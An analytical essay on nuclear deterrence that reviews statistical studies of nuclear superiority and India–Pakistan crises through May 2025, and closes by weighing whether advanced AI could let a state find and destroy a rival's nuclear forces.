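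| Main result | Superior states were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals | Nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time, others 32% |

Kroenig's figure comes from *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book. The effect is very large but rests on very few cases. In a draft paper, *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) re-analysed the data behind his article. Each pairing appears twice, once from each side, but the two entries are not independent, because if the United States beat the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union did not win. Kroenig tried to allow for this, but a coding error sorted the data into 17 groups instead of 26 and made the result look too certain.

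In his original analysis, a result at least this strong would have occurred by chance about 0.3 per cent of the time if superiority made no difference. Fixing the error raises this to about 4 per cent, and also correcting for the small number of cases raises it to about 7 per cent, just above the usual cut-off of 5 per cent. Leaving out any one of certain crises weakens the result further.

Higgins and colleagues also object to some of the cases, because France had no usable nuclear weapons during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and it is doubtful whether Israel had any in the Six-Day War of 1967. They found that the ability to retaliate after a first strike predicted success more consistently than superiority did, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises. The same caution applies to their own criticism, because a figure of 7 per cent shows only that 26 pairings cannot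 settle whether superiority is useful.

Sechser and Fuhrmann studied more threats, but nuclear states were the challengers in only 49 of their 242 challenger-target pairs, and ten of the 49 succeeded. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, reports that nuclear states succeeded even less often against targets without nuclear weapons, 16 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for all other threats. The failures include American demands that North Korea return the ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and that Iran free the embassy hostages in 1979. After Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for the balance of conventional forces, the stakes and other factors, the estimated chance of success was 29 per cent for a nuclear state and 41 per cent for a non-nuclear one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

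Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing things, and that using them as a punishment is too damaging to the state that uses them unless its survival is at stake. A nuclear attack on a disputed city could destroy the prize, and using nuclear weapons to free hostages would be absurd. Nuclear states in their data did not take noticeably more risks either. These states made a show of force in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent for other states.

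They also think Kroenig used the wrong data. About 85 per cent of the crises in the dataset he used contain no coercive threat. It records the Congo hostage crisis of 1964 as an American victory over the Soviet Union because Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft in a rescue that the Soviets denounced, although neither superpower had tried to coerce the other. The dataset also fails to separate successful threats from victories by force. The American ultimatum to Iraq in 1991 failed and war followed, yet many studies count the outcome as a victory.

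Kroenig (2013) criticized their data in turn on the political science blog The Duck of Minerva. He found it "bizarre" that almost nothing in their main results predicted whether a threat would succeed, and that some additional results seemed to show that weakness was an advantage. One commenter replied that the balance of conventional forces was significant in only one of 69 statistical models. Kroenig answered that his main concern was nuclear weapons, which appeared to be a liability in 10 of 29 models.

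Those results would be less bizarre if targets that fear a nuclear state give way before anybody makes a threat, because the recorded threats would then be mostly against stubborn targets. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for this kind of bias and got the same answer. They also found that nuclear states' demands were less often over territory or leadership than other states' demands, 51 per cent compared with 72 per cent. These checks are useful, but nobody can count the threats that a state did not need to make.

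The two findings could both be true. A larger arsenal might help one nuclear state stand up to another without making it easier to free hostages from Iran. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, take a position in between. They find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30 per cent of the time, and expect a large advantage to help when the two sides did not take it into account before the crisis. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, argue that different nuclear crises work in different ways, so it is unsurprising that the results change with the choice of cases and methods.

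I put more weight on Sechser and Fuhrmann's evidence because they define success more clearly and compare nuclear states with non-nuclear ones. But they mostly asked whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way, not whether a second nuclear state's weapons cancel out the first state's advantages. There is still very little evidence on that narrower question.

### The current argument for superiority

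In 2023, a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded that the United States needed a larger nuclear force, a different mix of forces, or both, because it faced Russia and China together. Preble and Ruiz object that more warheads add nothing once a country has enough that can survive an attack and inflict unacceptable damage. They also think that pursuing superiority makes rivals fear a first strike and build more weapons.

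Preble and Ruiz describe Kroenig's 2018 book as perhaps the most explicit recent case for superiority. It argues that the balance of forces affects the expected damage from a nuclear war, which varies a good deal and need not mean Armageddon. Critics they quote answer that once tens of weapons have hit major cities, differences in the size of the attack hardly matter. This reply is good when both sides can do that much damage, but weaker when one side might have only two or three missiles left, which is the situation existential deterrence is supposed to cover.

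Preble and Ruiz also repeat Sechser's argument that Kroenig's theory defeats itself. If both sides know the balance and it decides who wins, the weaker side should concede before a crisis begins. If they don't know the balance, it can't affect their decisions. But two states may know roughly who is ahead and still be unsure how much the other cares about the dispute, and a government unsure of the balance can still act on its best guess.

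Several scholars whose work Suh summarises in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* think the balance matters. They point out that nuclear states have constantly tried to make their rivals' forces easier to destroy, which would be irrational if they had nothing to gain by it. This shows that governments believe the balance matters, though they could be mistaken.

### Protecting an ally

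Few people doubt that a country would retaliate if somebody tried to destroy it, but it is much harder to believe that it would invite an attack on its own cities to save another country. Preble and Ruiz ask whether the United States would trade Boston for Berlin, or Honolulu for Taipei. They say this problem drove much of American nuclear strategy during the Cold War, but confine their own argument to deterring attacks on the United States. So even if they are right that superiority adds nothing to a country's own safety, they have left out one of the main reasons American governments wanted it.

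Suppose an enemy is overrunning an ally with conventional forces, and the protector must decide whether to use nuclear weapons to stop it. The protector loses 10 if the ally falls and 100 if the enemy retaliates. Success would only preserve what the protector already had, so G is 0 and the break-even probability is 10/100, or 10 per cent. If the chance of retaliation is higher than this, the protector should abandon its ally. If a first strike could reduce the protector's losses from retaliation to 20, the break-even probability would rise to 50 per cent. This is why a state that guarantees its allies' safety may want accurate missiles and defences that it would not need merely to retaliate.

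The strong version of existential deterrence makes a promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons even harder to believe. If a slight risk of losing one city is enough to deter any leader, it should deter an American president from using nuclear weapons to defend Berlin just as it deters a Soviet leader from attacking New York. Nuclear superiority could make the promise more credible only if it removed almost all risk of retaliation.

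Waltz would answer that the aggressor cannot be sure the protector will abandon its ally, and may be deterred by that doubt. But the allies have doubts too, which is why Healey thought it took much more credibility to reassure the Europeans than to deter the Russians. In October 1962, Bundy warned Kennedy that the allies would lose faith in American guarantees if he appeared to be trading away the defence of Turkey. Kennedy made the trade anyway but kept it secret, so nobody found out at the time whether Bundy was right.

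## What have small or secret arsenals failed to deter?

The fifth premise of existential deterrence is that nuclear weapons protect a country from more than nuclear attack. India and Pakistan have tested this more often than any other pair of states. They had secret nuclear programmes in 1990 and small, tested arsenals from 1998. In every decade since 1990, they have fought or come close to fighting.

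### Secrecy and the crisis of 1990

In December 1989 an uprising broke out in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and Pakistan soon began supporting it. Ganguly, in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* (2008), recounts what followed. Pakistani troops stayed near the border after the largest peacetime exercise their army had ever held. India deployed up to 200,000 soldiers and paramilitaries in Kashmir, and Pakistan's prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, promised a "thousand-year war". In spring 1990 Washington sent Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, to both capitals. He told the Pakistanis that they lost in every American war game. Tensions eased within two weeks of his visit.

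India had exploded one nuclear device, in 1974, and Pakistan had never tested one. Each believed the other could assemble a bomb, but neither government would say whether it had any, how many, or where they were. This deliberate secrecy is called opacity.

Devin Hagerty, whose term "first-strike uncertainty" Wu borrowed, thought opacity strengthened deterrence. Like Waltz, he focused on what the attacker didn't know, arguing that nobody in Delhi or Islamabad could have been confident of a completely successful first strike. He also argued that secretive new nuclear states were safer than the superpowers because they targeted cities rather than each other's weapons, which gave them less reason to launch quickly.

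In *The Consequences of Nuclear Proliferation* (1998), Hagerty compares the 1990 crisis with an earlier one. In January 1987, when Pakistan's nuclear capability was still rudimentary, India and Pakistan nearly went to war over a huge Indian military exercise called Brasstacks. In 1990 both knew that a war could become nuclear, and both were more careful. He found little evidence that either side had prepared a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

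The comparison is suggestive, but the crises differed in other ways. Most of the tanks on both sides stayed in their peacetime positions in 1990, and the Gates mission gave both governments an excuse to step back. Even if fear of the bomb restrained them, that doesn't show that secrecy helped, because two states with openly declared arsenals might have been just as careful.

### What ten peaceful crises would prove

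Replying to Hagerty in *Nuclear Deterrence and the 1990 Indo-Pakistani Crisis*, Fetter (1996) accepted that Hagerty might be right about 1990 but thought he had shown very little about deterrence in general. If one crisis in a hundred between nuclear states ended in nuclear war, many people would find that risk intolerable, yet ten crises in a row would pass peacefully 90 per cent of the time. If the risk were one in ten, ten in a row would still pass peacefully about a third of the time. It would take about 300 crises without a war to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 1 per cent. Fetter's own comparison was with the Space Shuttle, which flew successfully 24 times before *Challenger* was lost.

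Fetter also found the details of past crises alarming. During the Cuban missile crisis, American radar operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, because someone had put a training tape into the system. At a base in California, the Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles and then launched the tenth in a routine test. Fetter answered the argument that deterrence survived these mistakes by citing the physicist Richard Feynman's remarks on the space shuttle, whose managers had treated earlier flights with damaged seals as evidence that the seals were safe.

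A handful of peaceful crises cannot show that the risk is tiny, but pessimists cannot use them to show that it is large either. Fetter acknowledged that fear of nuclear attack may have prevented a fourth war between India and Pakistan, but asked how much risk that involved.

American nuclear planning casts doubt on Hagerty's best point, his inference that leaders who could not be confident of a clean first strike would not attempt one. As late as 1961, American officers believed that massive pre-emptive strikes "should permit the United States to prevail" in a general nuclear war, although they expected part of the Soviet long-range force to hit the United States. Some of them recommended such an attack. The Soviet arsenal they were prepared to face was far larger than India's or Pakistan's in the 1990s.

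Kennedy did not order the attack, so the example shows only that generals may plan and recommend a first strike despite expecting retaliation. That is still worrying in a country where generals can overrule politicians. Fetter thought civilian control would often be weaker in new nuclear states, and Pakistan's army has taken power several times.

### Two kinds of secret

Fetter added that opacity can lead a rival to underestimate an arsenal as easily as to fear it. He noted that American officers lost much of their enthusiasm for preventive war as they learned more about Soviet forces, and he thought Soviet attitudes to China changed in the same way. This fits the evidence that Soviet officials in 1969 worried little about China's few bombers and missiles.

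The disagreement is clearer if one separates secrecy about where the weapons are from secrecy about whether they exist. Suppose an attacker knows that a rival has a few bombs and where they are, and estimates a 5 per cent chance that any would survive a first strike. If the rival hides the sites, that estimate might rise to 40 per cent. But if the rival also hides the programme so well that the attacker sees only a one-in-twenty chance that it has a working bomb, the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation falls to 2 per cent, and the rival would have been better off hiding nothing. A government with a secret AI capability would face the same trade-off.

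India and Pakistan in 1990 were close to the best case for Hagerty, since each was fairly sure the other could build a bomb and unsure of everything else. But secrecy causes problems at home too. Fetter pointed out that an arsenal kept in pieces is unlikely to explode by accident, but its survival depends on the enemy not finding the pieces. Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice mistakes. The Soviet units that took missiles to Cuba in 1962 worked in such secrecy that they failed to camouflage the sites properly.

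### Does possession alone deter?

Many statistical studies have divided states into those with nuclear weapons and those without, so Pakistan counts the same as the United States. Narang (2013), in *What Does it Take to Deter?*, calls this an "existential bias" because it assumes that merely having the weapons should be enough to deter armed conflict. He sorted the smaller nuclear powers by posture, meaning what they intend to use the weapons for and how they organise and control them. He then examined how often other states started conflicts with them and how far those conflicts escalated.

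| Posture | What the weapons are for | Examples | Effect on conventional conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic | Getting a powerful friend, usually the United States, to step in | Israel until 1991, South Africa, Pakistan until 1998 | Little |
| Assured retaliation | Hitting back after a nuclear attack | China, India | Did not deter intense conflict |
| Asymmetric escalation | Using nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack | France, Pakistan since 1998 | Deterred both the start of conflicts and their escalation |

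On Narang's evidence, just having nuclear weapons does little to deter conventional attack. A state gets that protection only by preparing to use them first, and this posture raises the chance of nuclear use once a crisis has begun.

Narang's statistics have serious weaknesses. *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015) discusses his book on the subject, and in it Andrew Coe thought the statistical analysis was the book's weakest part. A country with a dangerous neighbour may choose its posture because of that neighbour, and may be attacked more often whatever posture it chooses. Narang left this threat out of his calculations, though his own theory makes it a main reason for choosing a posture. He admitted that his results could not establish cause and effect but thought his approach was the soundest available.

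The omission could hide an effect as well as exaggerate one. In Narang's theory, a state adopts asymmetric escalation when it faces a stronger neighbour and has no patron, so one would expect such a state to be attacked more often than others. But the evidence for this posture comes from only two countries, and one of them, France, had West Germany and the rest of NATO between it and the Soviet army.

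Narang's labels can also mislead, because "assured retaliation" describes what a government wants its weapons for, whether or not enough of them would survive an attack. He puts China in this category from 1964, when it could not be sure of retaliating. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, notes that the category includes India from 1974, although India did not turn its nuclear device into a weapon until 1988. If such a state was attacked, it may have been because it had almost nothing to retaliate with.

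Narang (2010), in *Posturing for Peace?*, tried to get closer to cause and effect by comparing Pakistan before and after it moved from a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation in 1998, while India's posture stayed the same. This is a sensible design, but both countries also held open nuclear tests that year, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new posture from the effect of ending secrecy.

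The result also depends on what counts as success. Narang treats 1987 and 1990 as failures for Pakistan because India moved troops, and later crises as successes because India held back. Montgomery thinks it is unreasonable to expect nuclear weapons to stop a rival from moving troops inside its own territory. India did not invade in 1987 or 1990, so Pakistan's earlier posture had arguably achieved what mattered. If he is right, Narang's evidence against existential deterrence is weaker than the table suggests.

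### Israel in October 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai and on the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. Israel had never admitted to having nuclear weapons, but its neighbours had good reason to suspect that it did. Coe finds it clear that this hidden arsenal was not enough to deter a serious attack.

Montgomery replies that Israel's arsenal was meant to bring in the United States, which did resupply Israel with munitions during the war. The arsenal may have mattered less than this suggests, since the Soviet Union was supplying Egypt and Syria, which gave Washington reason enough to help Israel.

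The 1973 attack is strong evidence against the broad claim that nuclear weapons prevent war. It is much weaker evidence against the narrow claim that the possibility of retaliation deters a nuclear attack or an attempt to conquer the country. Egypt and Syria were trying to recover occupied land, a case Waltz had expressly left out of his argument, and Egypt's first objective was to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of desert beyond it. Refuting the narrow claim would require a case in which a state launched a nuclear attack on, or tried to conquer, a rival it knew had nuclear weapons.

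Egypt's modest objective is not good evidence for the narrow claim either, because its army needed the protection of anti-aircraft missiles near the canal and would have had to worry about the Israeli air force even if Israel had never built nuclear weapons.

### The stability–instability paradox

If nuclear weapons make all-out war too dangerous, they may make small wars safer. According to Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited aggression more likely. The political scientist Glenn Snyder developed the idea, which became known as the stability–instability paradox.

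The break-even probability of retaliation shows how an arsenal can deter an invasion but not a limited attack. With the earlier values (1 for success, a loss of 100 from retaliation and no cost to waiting), it is about 1 per cent. Suppose the chance of retaliation is 0.5 per cent for seizing a few hilltops and 10 per cent for a full invasion. The attacker should then take the hilltops but not invade. Even if a successful invasion were worth five times as much, the break-even probability would rise to only 4.8 per cent, still below the 10 per cent chance of retaliation.

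In Cold War Europe, the Soviet Union seemed to have the stronger army, and doubts about America's promise to defend its allies made an invasion look less likely to end in nuclear war. NATO therefore tried to make nuclear escalation more likely, for example by stationing American troops and short-range nuclear weapons in an invading army's path.

Kapur (2005) argues in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* that this logic fails in South Asia because Pakistan, which wants to change the border, is the weaker side. When he wrote, India had about twice as many soldiers and combat aircraft. Pakistan might do well for the first few weeks of a war, but after six weeks India could have about 28 divisions in place against Pakistan's 21. If nuclear escalation were very unlikely, India could answer an incursion by invading Pakistan, so Pakistan would not dare to attempt one.

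On Kapur's account, Pakistan can take the hilltops because an Indian invasion would carry a serious risk of nuclear war. The danger also attracts foreign diplomats, who may press India to negotiate over Kashmir. In terms of the example, Pakistan needs its own incursion to carry a low risk and India's most powerful response to carry a high one.

The original version of the paradox has some statistical support. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) reports that a move from nuclear instability to nuclear stability between two states is associated with a 950 per cent increase in the probability of a militarised dispute. A 2 per cent chance, for example, would become 21 per cent. Such disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, so this does not mean ten times as many wars. The finding fits Narang's result that even assured retaliation does not prevent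 conventional conflict. It is harder to reconcile with Kapur's account, but he was explaining one unusual pair of states, and an average over many pairs could easily hide what happened in that one.

A nuclear state still needs an army. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* uses a formal model to suggest that the risk of accidental escalation can either reduce or increase the conventional forces needed for deterrence. It can reduce them because it makes any war worse for the challenger.

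### Kargil and the crisis of 2001–02

The Soviet Union and China fought on a small scale along their border in 1969, when both had nuclear weapons. Hagerty wrote in 1998 that no law of international relations was more ironclad than the rule that "nuclear weapon states do not fight wars with one another". In the spring of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested their weapons, Indian patrols found intruders occupying mountain positions above the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir.

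Pakistan said the fighters were locals, but most were its own soldiers. They held a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a front of about 150 kilometres, overlooking the road that supplies Indian troops in Ladakh. India attacked uphill with infantry and artillery, and in late May it sent in aircraft, with orders not to cross the Line of Control. Pakistan's foreign secretary then warned that his country would use "any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory. By July Pakistan was losing ground, and President Clinton told its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to withdraw. More than 1,000 people had died in the fighting, enough to meet the usual threshold for calling a conflict a war.

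India's nuclear weapons did not deter the incursion. Ganguly thinks Pakistan's weapons limited India's response, although he concedes that he infers this without clear public statements from Indian leaders. The Indian government was nationalist and facing an election, the public was furious, and the army had the means to attack elsewhere. He doubts that concern for world opinion could have restrained the government. A comparison with 1965 supports his view. That year, before either country had nuclear weapons, India answered a Pakistani incursion into Kashmir by sending its army across the international border towards Lahore.

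World opinion may have mattered more than Ganguly allows. Sood (2026) writes in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that Indian officials thought their restraint had benefited India politically. Even China advised a return to the earlier positions, and India was recovering the heights without having to widen the war.

The next crisis, in December 2001, provides better evidence of what Indian leaders were thinking. Gunmen from groups based in Pakistan attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised, Pakistan did the same, and nearly a million soldiers faced each other for months, but India did not attack. Brajesh Mishra, the Indian national security adviser, later said officials were fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if Indian troops crossed the border. "Actual use is uncertain, perhaps doubtful," he added, but there was bound to be an all-out war.

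This is close to what Waltz would predict, since a senior official thought nuclear use was doubtful and his government still held back. But Mishra may have been at least as worried about all-out conventional war. The Indian army had also taken more than a month to assemble its main forces, and by then Pakistan was ready.

### Four days in May 2025

After 2002, India looked for ways to punish Pakistan without invading it. In 2016 its special forces raided militant camps just across the Line of Control. In 2019 its aircraft bombed a camp at Balakot, outside Kashmir. Pakistan shot down an Indian aircraft the next day and announced that its nuclear command had met.

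On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any part in the attack. Sood, a retired Indian diplomat, describes what happened next. Early on 7 May, India struck nine sites with missiles, bombs and armed drones, including the headquarters of two militant groups in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. The strikes lasted 25 minutes, and India then told the Pakistani army that it had avoided military targets and would stop there unless Pakistan escalated. India claimed to have killed a hundred terrorists. Pakistan reported 31 civilian deaths and said it had shot down five Indian aircraft, a figure that Indian officials denied.

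Both sides fired drones and missiles over the next three nights. Pakistan said it hit 26 targets, while India acknowledged limited damage at four air stations. On the morning of 10 May, India attacked nine Pakistani military airfields. One was at Chaklala in Rawalpindi, where the Pakistani army has its headquarters.

India and Pakistan did very little nuclear signalling. On 9 May, American officials picked up reports that Pakistan was about to convene its National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use. Vice President JD Vance, who had called the conflict "none of our business" a day earlier, phoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a dramatic escalation. Pakistan's defence minister said on 10 May that the authority had not met. A ceasefire began at five that afternoon, after the two armies' directors of operations spoke. President Trump said that the United States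 had mediated it, and Pakistan thanked him. India insisted that the two sides had settled it themselves.

Sood thinks both governments managed the escalation rather well. But the episode counts against Narang's argument, because Pakistan had the posture that was supposed to deter conventional attack. Its doctrine of "full spectrum deterrence" covers conventional as well as nuclear threats, and Pakistan has a missile with a range of only 70 kilometres for use against an invading army. India still attacked targets across Pakistan, including military bases.

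Modi said afterwards that India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". Some Pakistanis think Indians are drawing a dangerous lesson. *Dangerous myth of the nuclear bluff*, a commentary in the Pakistani newspaper The News, argues that a government that dismisses its rival's signals as noise will take larger risks, and that strikes meant to be controlled can quickly provoke responses that leave both sides with fewer choices. Fetter's arithmetic also applies here. India has struck Pakistan three times since 2016 without a nuclear war, but three cases are too few to show that the risk is low.

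Pakistan's problem was probably not a shortage of warheads. Neither Pakistan nor India publishes the size of its arsenal, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had estimated that each had 160 to 180 warheads. *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia* (Akram, 2026) reports that SIPRI now estimates that India has 190, of which 12 are deployed. Russia has thousands, yet Ukraine, which has none, sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Ukrainians believed that their country's existence was at stake, so they had much to lose by holding back.

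The Indian attack in 2025 was also limited. Indian aircraft stayed in their own airspace after the first night, as Pakistan's did, and no army crossed the border. The attack did not come close to meeting the condition for nuclear use that Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear forces, had given in 2002. He said that Pakistan would use the weapons only "if the very existence of Pakistan as a state is at stake".

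In 1971, when neither country had nuclear weapons, an Indian invasion helped East Pakistan break away and become Bangladesh. India has attempted nothing similar since. Pakistan's bomb may be the reason, but India would also be content with the Line of Control as a permanent border and has shown no wish to govern Pakistan. Events in South Asia have not contradicted the narrow claim, partly because nobody there has had much reason to test it.

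## Could advanced AI remove the chance of nuclear retaliation?

In the cases so far, an attacker could rarely be sure of finding all the victim's weapons, but advanced AI might change that. If one surviving weapon is enough to deter an attack, even a state with far better AI than its rivals could not safely attack them unless it could destroy, block or shoot down all their weapons.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, doubt that AI will remove the chance of nuclear retaliation. They made their case in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) and explained it in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. They point out that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still struggle to coerce it. If AI only makes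 a country richer and its army stronger, they expect nuclear weapons to keep limiting what it can demand.

### Finding missiles and submarines

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. American satellites, aircraft and radio intercepts probably already provide more data than human analysts can review. AI could process the data much faster and shrink the area that an attacker would have to search and bombard.

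But as the political scientist and former Pentagon official Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an attacker that locates a truck must still send the location to a weapon, and the weapon must arrive before the truck moves on. The attacker must do this for every truck in a large country at about the same time. The defender can make this harder by hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers or driving faster, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's. In a war, the defender could also attack the attacker's satellites.

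Submarines are even harder to find. Radar hardly works through seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but watching even part of an ocean would take a huge number of underwater drones, which have little power and limited ability to communicate. The defender can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines, and Russia and China can guard their submarines in waters close to home. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

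Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, although Winter-Levy thinks the United States never came close to being able to disarm it.

Suppose a rival has six submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If their fates are independent, the chance of destroying all six is only 74 per cent. A leader who loses nothing by waiting would need roughly a 99 per cent chance to break even, which requires a 99.8 per cent chance against each submarine. But a new way of detecting one submarine would probably reveal the others too. The attack would then tend to succeed or fail against all six together, so the chance of destroying them all might be close to 95 per cent. States therefore have a good reason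 to keep several different kinds of weapon, since one discovery is unlikely to expose them all.

### Command systems and missile defence

An attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and command posts. AI is little help against a bunker 700 metres underground, because the bunker is hard to destroy even if the attacker knows where it is.

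Winter-Levy thinks cyber-attacks are the most plausible way for AI to reduce the chance of retaliation, and the hardest to assess. AI might find flaws that let an attacker interrupt warnings or orders. But the defender can use AI to look for the same flaws, and can keep several networks running on different software. The attacker also cannot test its malware on the real network, because an intrusion might look like the start of a nuclear attack.

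Even if an attack on the command system worked, somebody might still retaliate. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for a similar purpose. Disrupting the command system may therefore only delay retaliation. The delay helps the attacker if it can find and destroy the remaining weapons in that time.

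Missile defence is the last chance to stop retaliatory missiles. A long-range missile travels at about twenty times the speed of sound and arrives in less than half an hour. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* credits the United States with 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If each interceptor hits or misses independently, a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 200 would require thirteen interceptors per warhead, or 2,600 in total. If each warhead came with nine decoys that the defence could not distinguish from it, the total would rise to 26,000.

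AI might learn to recognise decoys, but only from data that the other side has good reason to falsify. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing, or a bomb on a pleasure boat, which worried Jan Lodal.

### The case that AI could succeed

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the strongest case on the other side. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argues that cost, not the laws of physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach. With enough money, a state could search the oceans with satellites and underwater drones and keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the intellectual work of designing and producing such systems, cutting their cost by a factor of ten.

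A country with a large lead in AI could then build faster than its rival could respond. In his longer essay, Pimpale estimates that it might be able to disarm the rival two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. He expects a new submarine to take at least five to seven years, even with very advanced AI doing most of the design work. He thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be most feasible, because most weapons are then in known places and only a few submarines are at sea. In Wu's model of China's forces, the result also depended heavily on warning. Pimpale is most uncertain about whether the attacker could coordinate months of preparation without anyone noticing.

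His argument depends on the "cost-exchange ratio", or how much one side must spend to cancel out what the other side spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so building interceptors doesn't make sense. It would make sense if they cost only $100,000, but that would require a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, and the other side could still add cheap decoys.

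Even a tenfold reduction in costs may be optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all this work at no cost, total costs would fall by only half to two-thirds. The rest of the savings would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing. It can cost over $100,000, even though its components may cost only a few thousand. He does not count on better robots, which could reduce costs further.

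AI could also speed up the underlying science. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress. Before its first deployment, the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would already face sensors fifty years more advanced than its designers expected it to face at the end of its life. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows that a twenty-year estimate like Stefanick's is reassuring only if science advances at roughly its usual pace.

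Past expectations about AI are not very reassuring either. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers, on average, expected it to take about 45 years for AI to do mathematical research by itself. Pimpale notes that nine years later, OpenAI had already made discoveries in mathematics and physics. Horowitz's doubts about finding submarines concern AI built for particular tasks, so they may not apply to a system that can invent new kinds of sensor.

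Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could change their conclusion. They say it depends on whether the attacker's AI improves faster than the defender can adapt. If it does, the defender's weapons may be vulnerable for a time. The defender might not know, because outsiders can't see that a rival has become better at analysing data it already collects. A network of ocean sensors or orbiting interceptors would be much more visible. This is a problem for Pimpale's attacker, which relies on large projects like these to deal with whatever its first strike misses. He suggests disguising some of them, but admits that espionage could expose the scheme.

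### Geist's argument from deception

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks that better computers will not make the battlefield transparent. One of his reasons, according to Lin's (2025) review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, is that the data may be wrong because a sensor is faulty or the enemy has planted false information. An analyst needs some theory about which data to ignore, and more data of the same doubtful quality cannot show that the theory is right.

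The second reason comes from computer science. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. More readings rule out some of these arrangements but also make the calculation harder. The computing power needed can grow faster than anyone can supply it, so the calculation could take far too long to help someone planning an attack.

Lin admires the book but points out two ways around the second problem. The result applies to the worst case, and real cases may be much easier. A nearly right answer can also be far quicker to find than an exact one, though it may not help in a disarming strike, since one missed submarine could destroy the attacker's cities. The first point is more serious, because finding a handful of real submarines may be far easier than the worst case. This part of Geist's argument therefore cannot guarantee that they will stay hidden.

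His argument about deception is stronger. The defender knows its own forces and can test its tricks against simulated attacks, whereas the attacker may first meet some of those tricks during the war. Geist describes "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz (2025), in another review of the book, explains as systems that combine methods such as AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. An attacker with better AI might see through many of these but could not check that it had seen through them all.

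### Would the attacker trust the machine?

Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, so the real chance that a weapon survives is only part of the problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory must be to justify a first strike:

required value = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation and I is a fixed cost of acting. This is the earlier break-even calculation turned around, with no loss from waiting. If D is 100 and I is zero, victory must be worth about 11 when the chance of success is 90 per cent, 1 when it is 99 per cent and 0.1 when it is 99.9 per cent. A small change in the attacker's confidence can therefore make a large difference to what seems worth a nuclear war.

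Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials told him that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. He would have good reason to hesitate. Suppose the system's estimate of the chance of retaliation is 0.1 per cent, but the president thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that China has fooled it, in which case the chance of retaliation is 50 per cent. The overall chance is then about 2.6 per cent, enough to deter a leader who loses nothing by waiting. Almost all of that risk comes from his doubt about the system, and he would attack if he trusted it completely.

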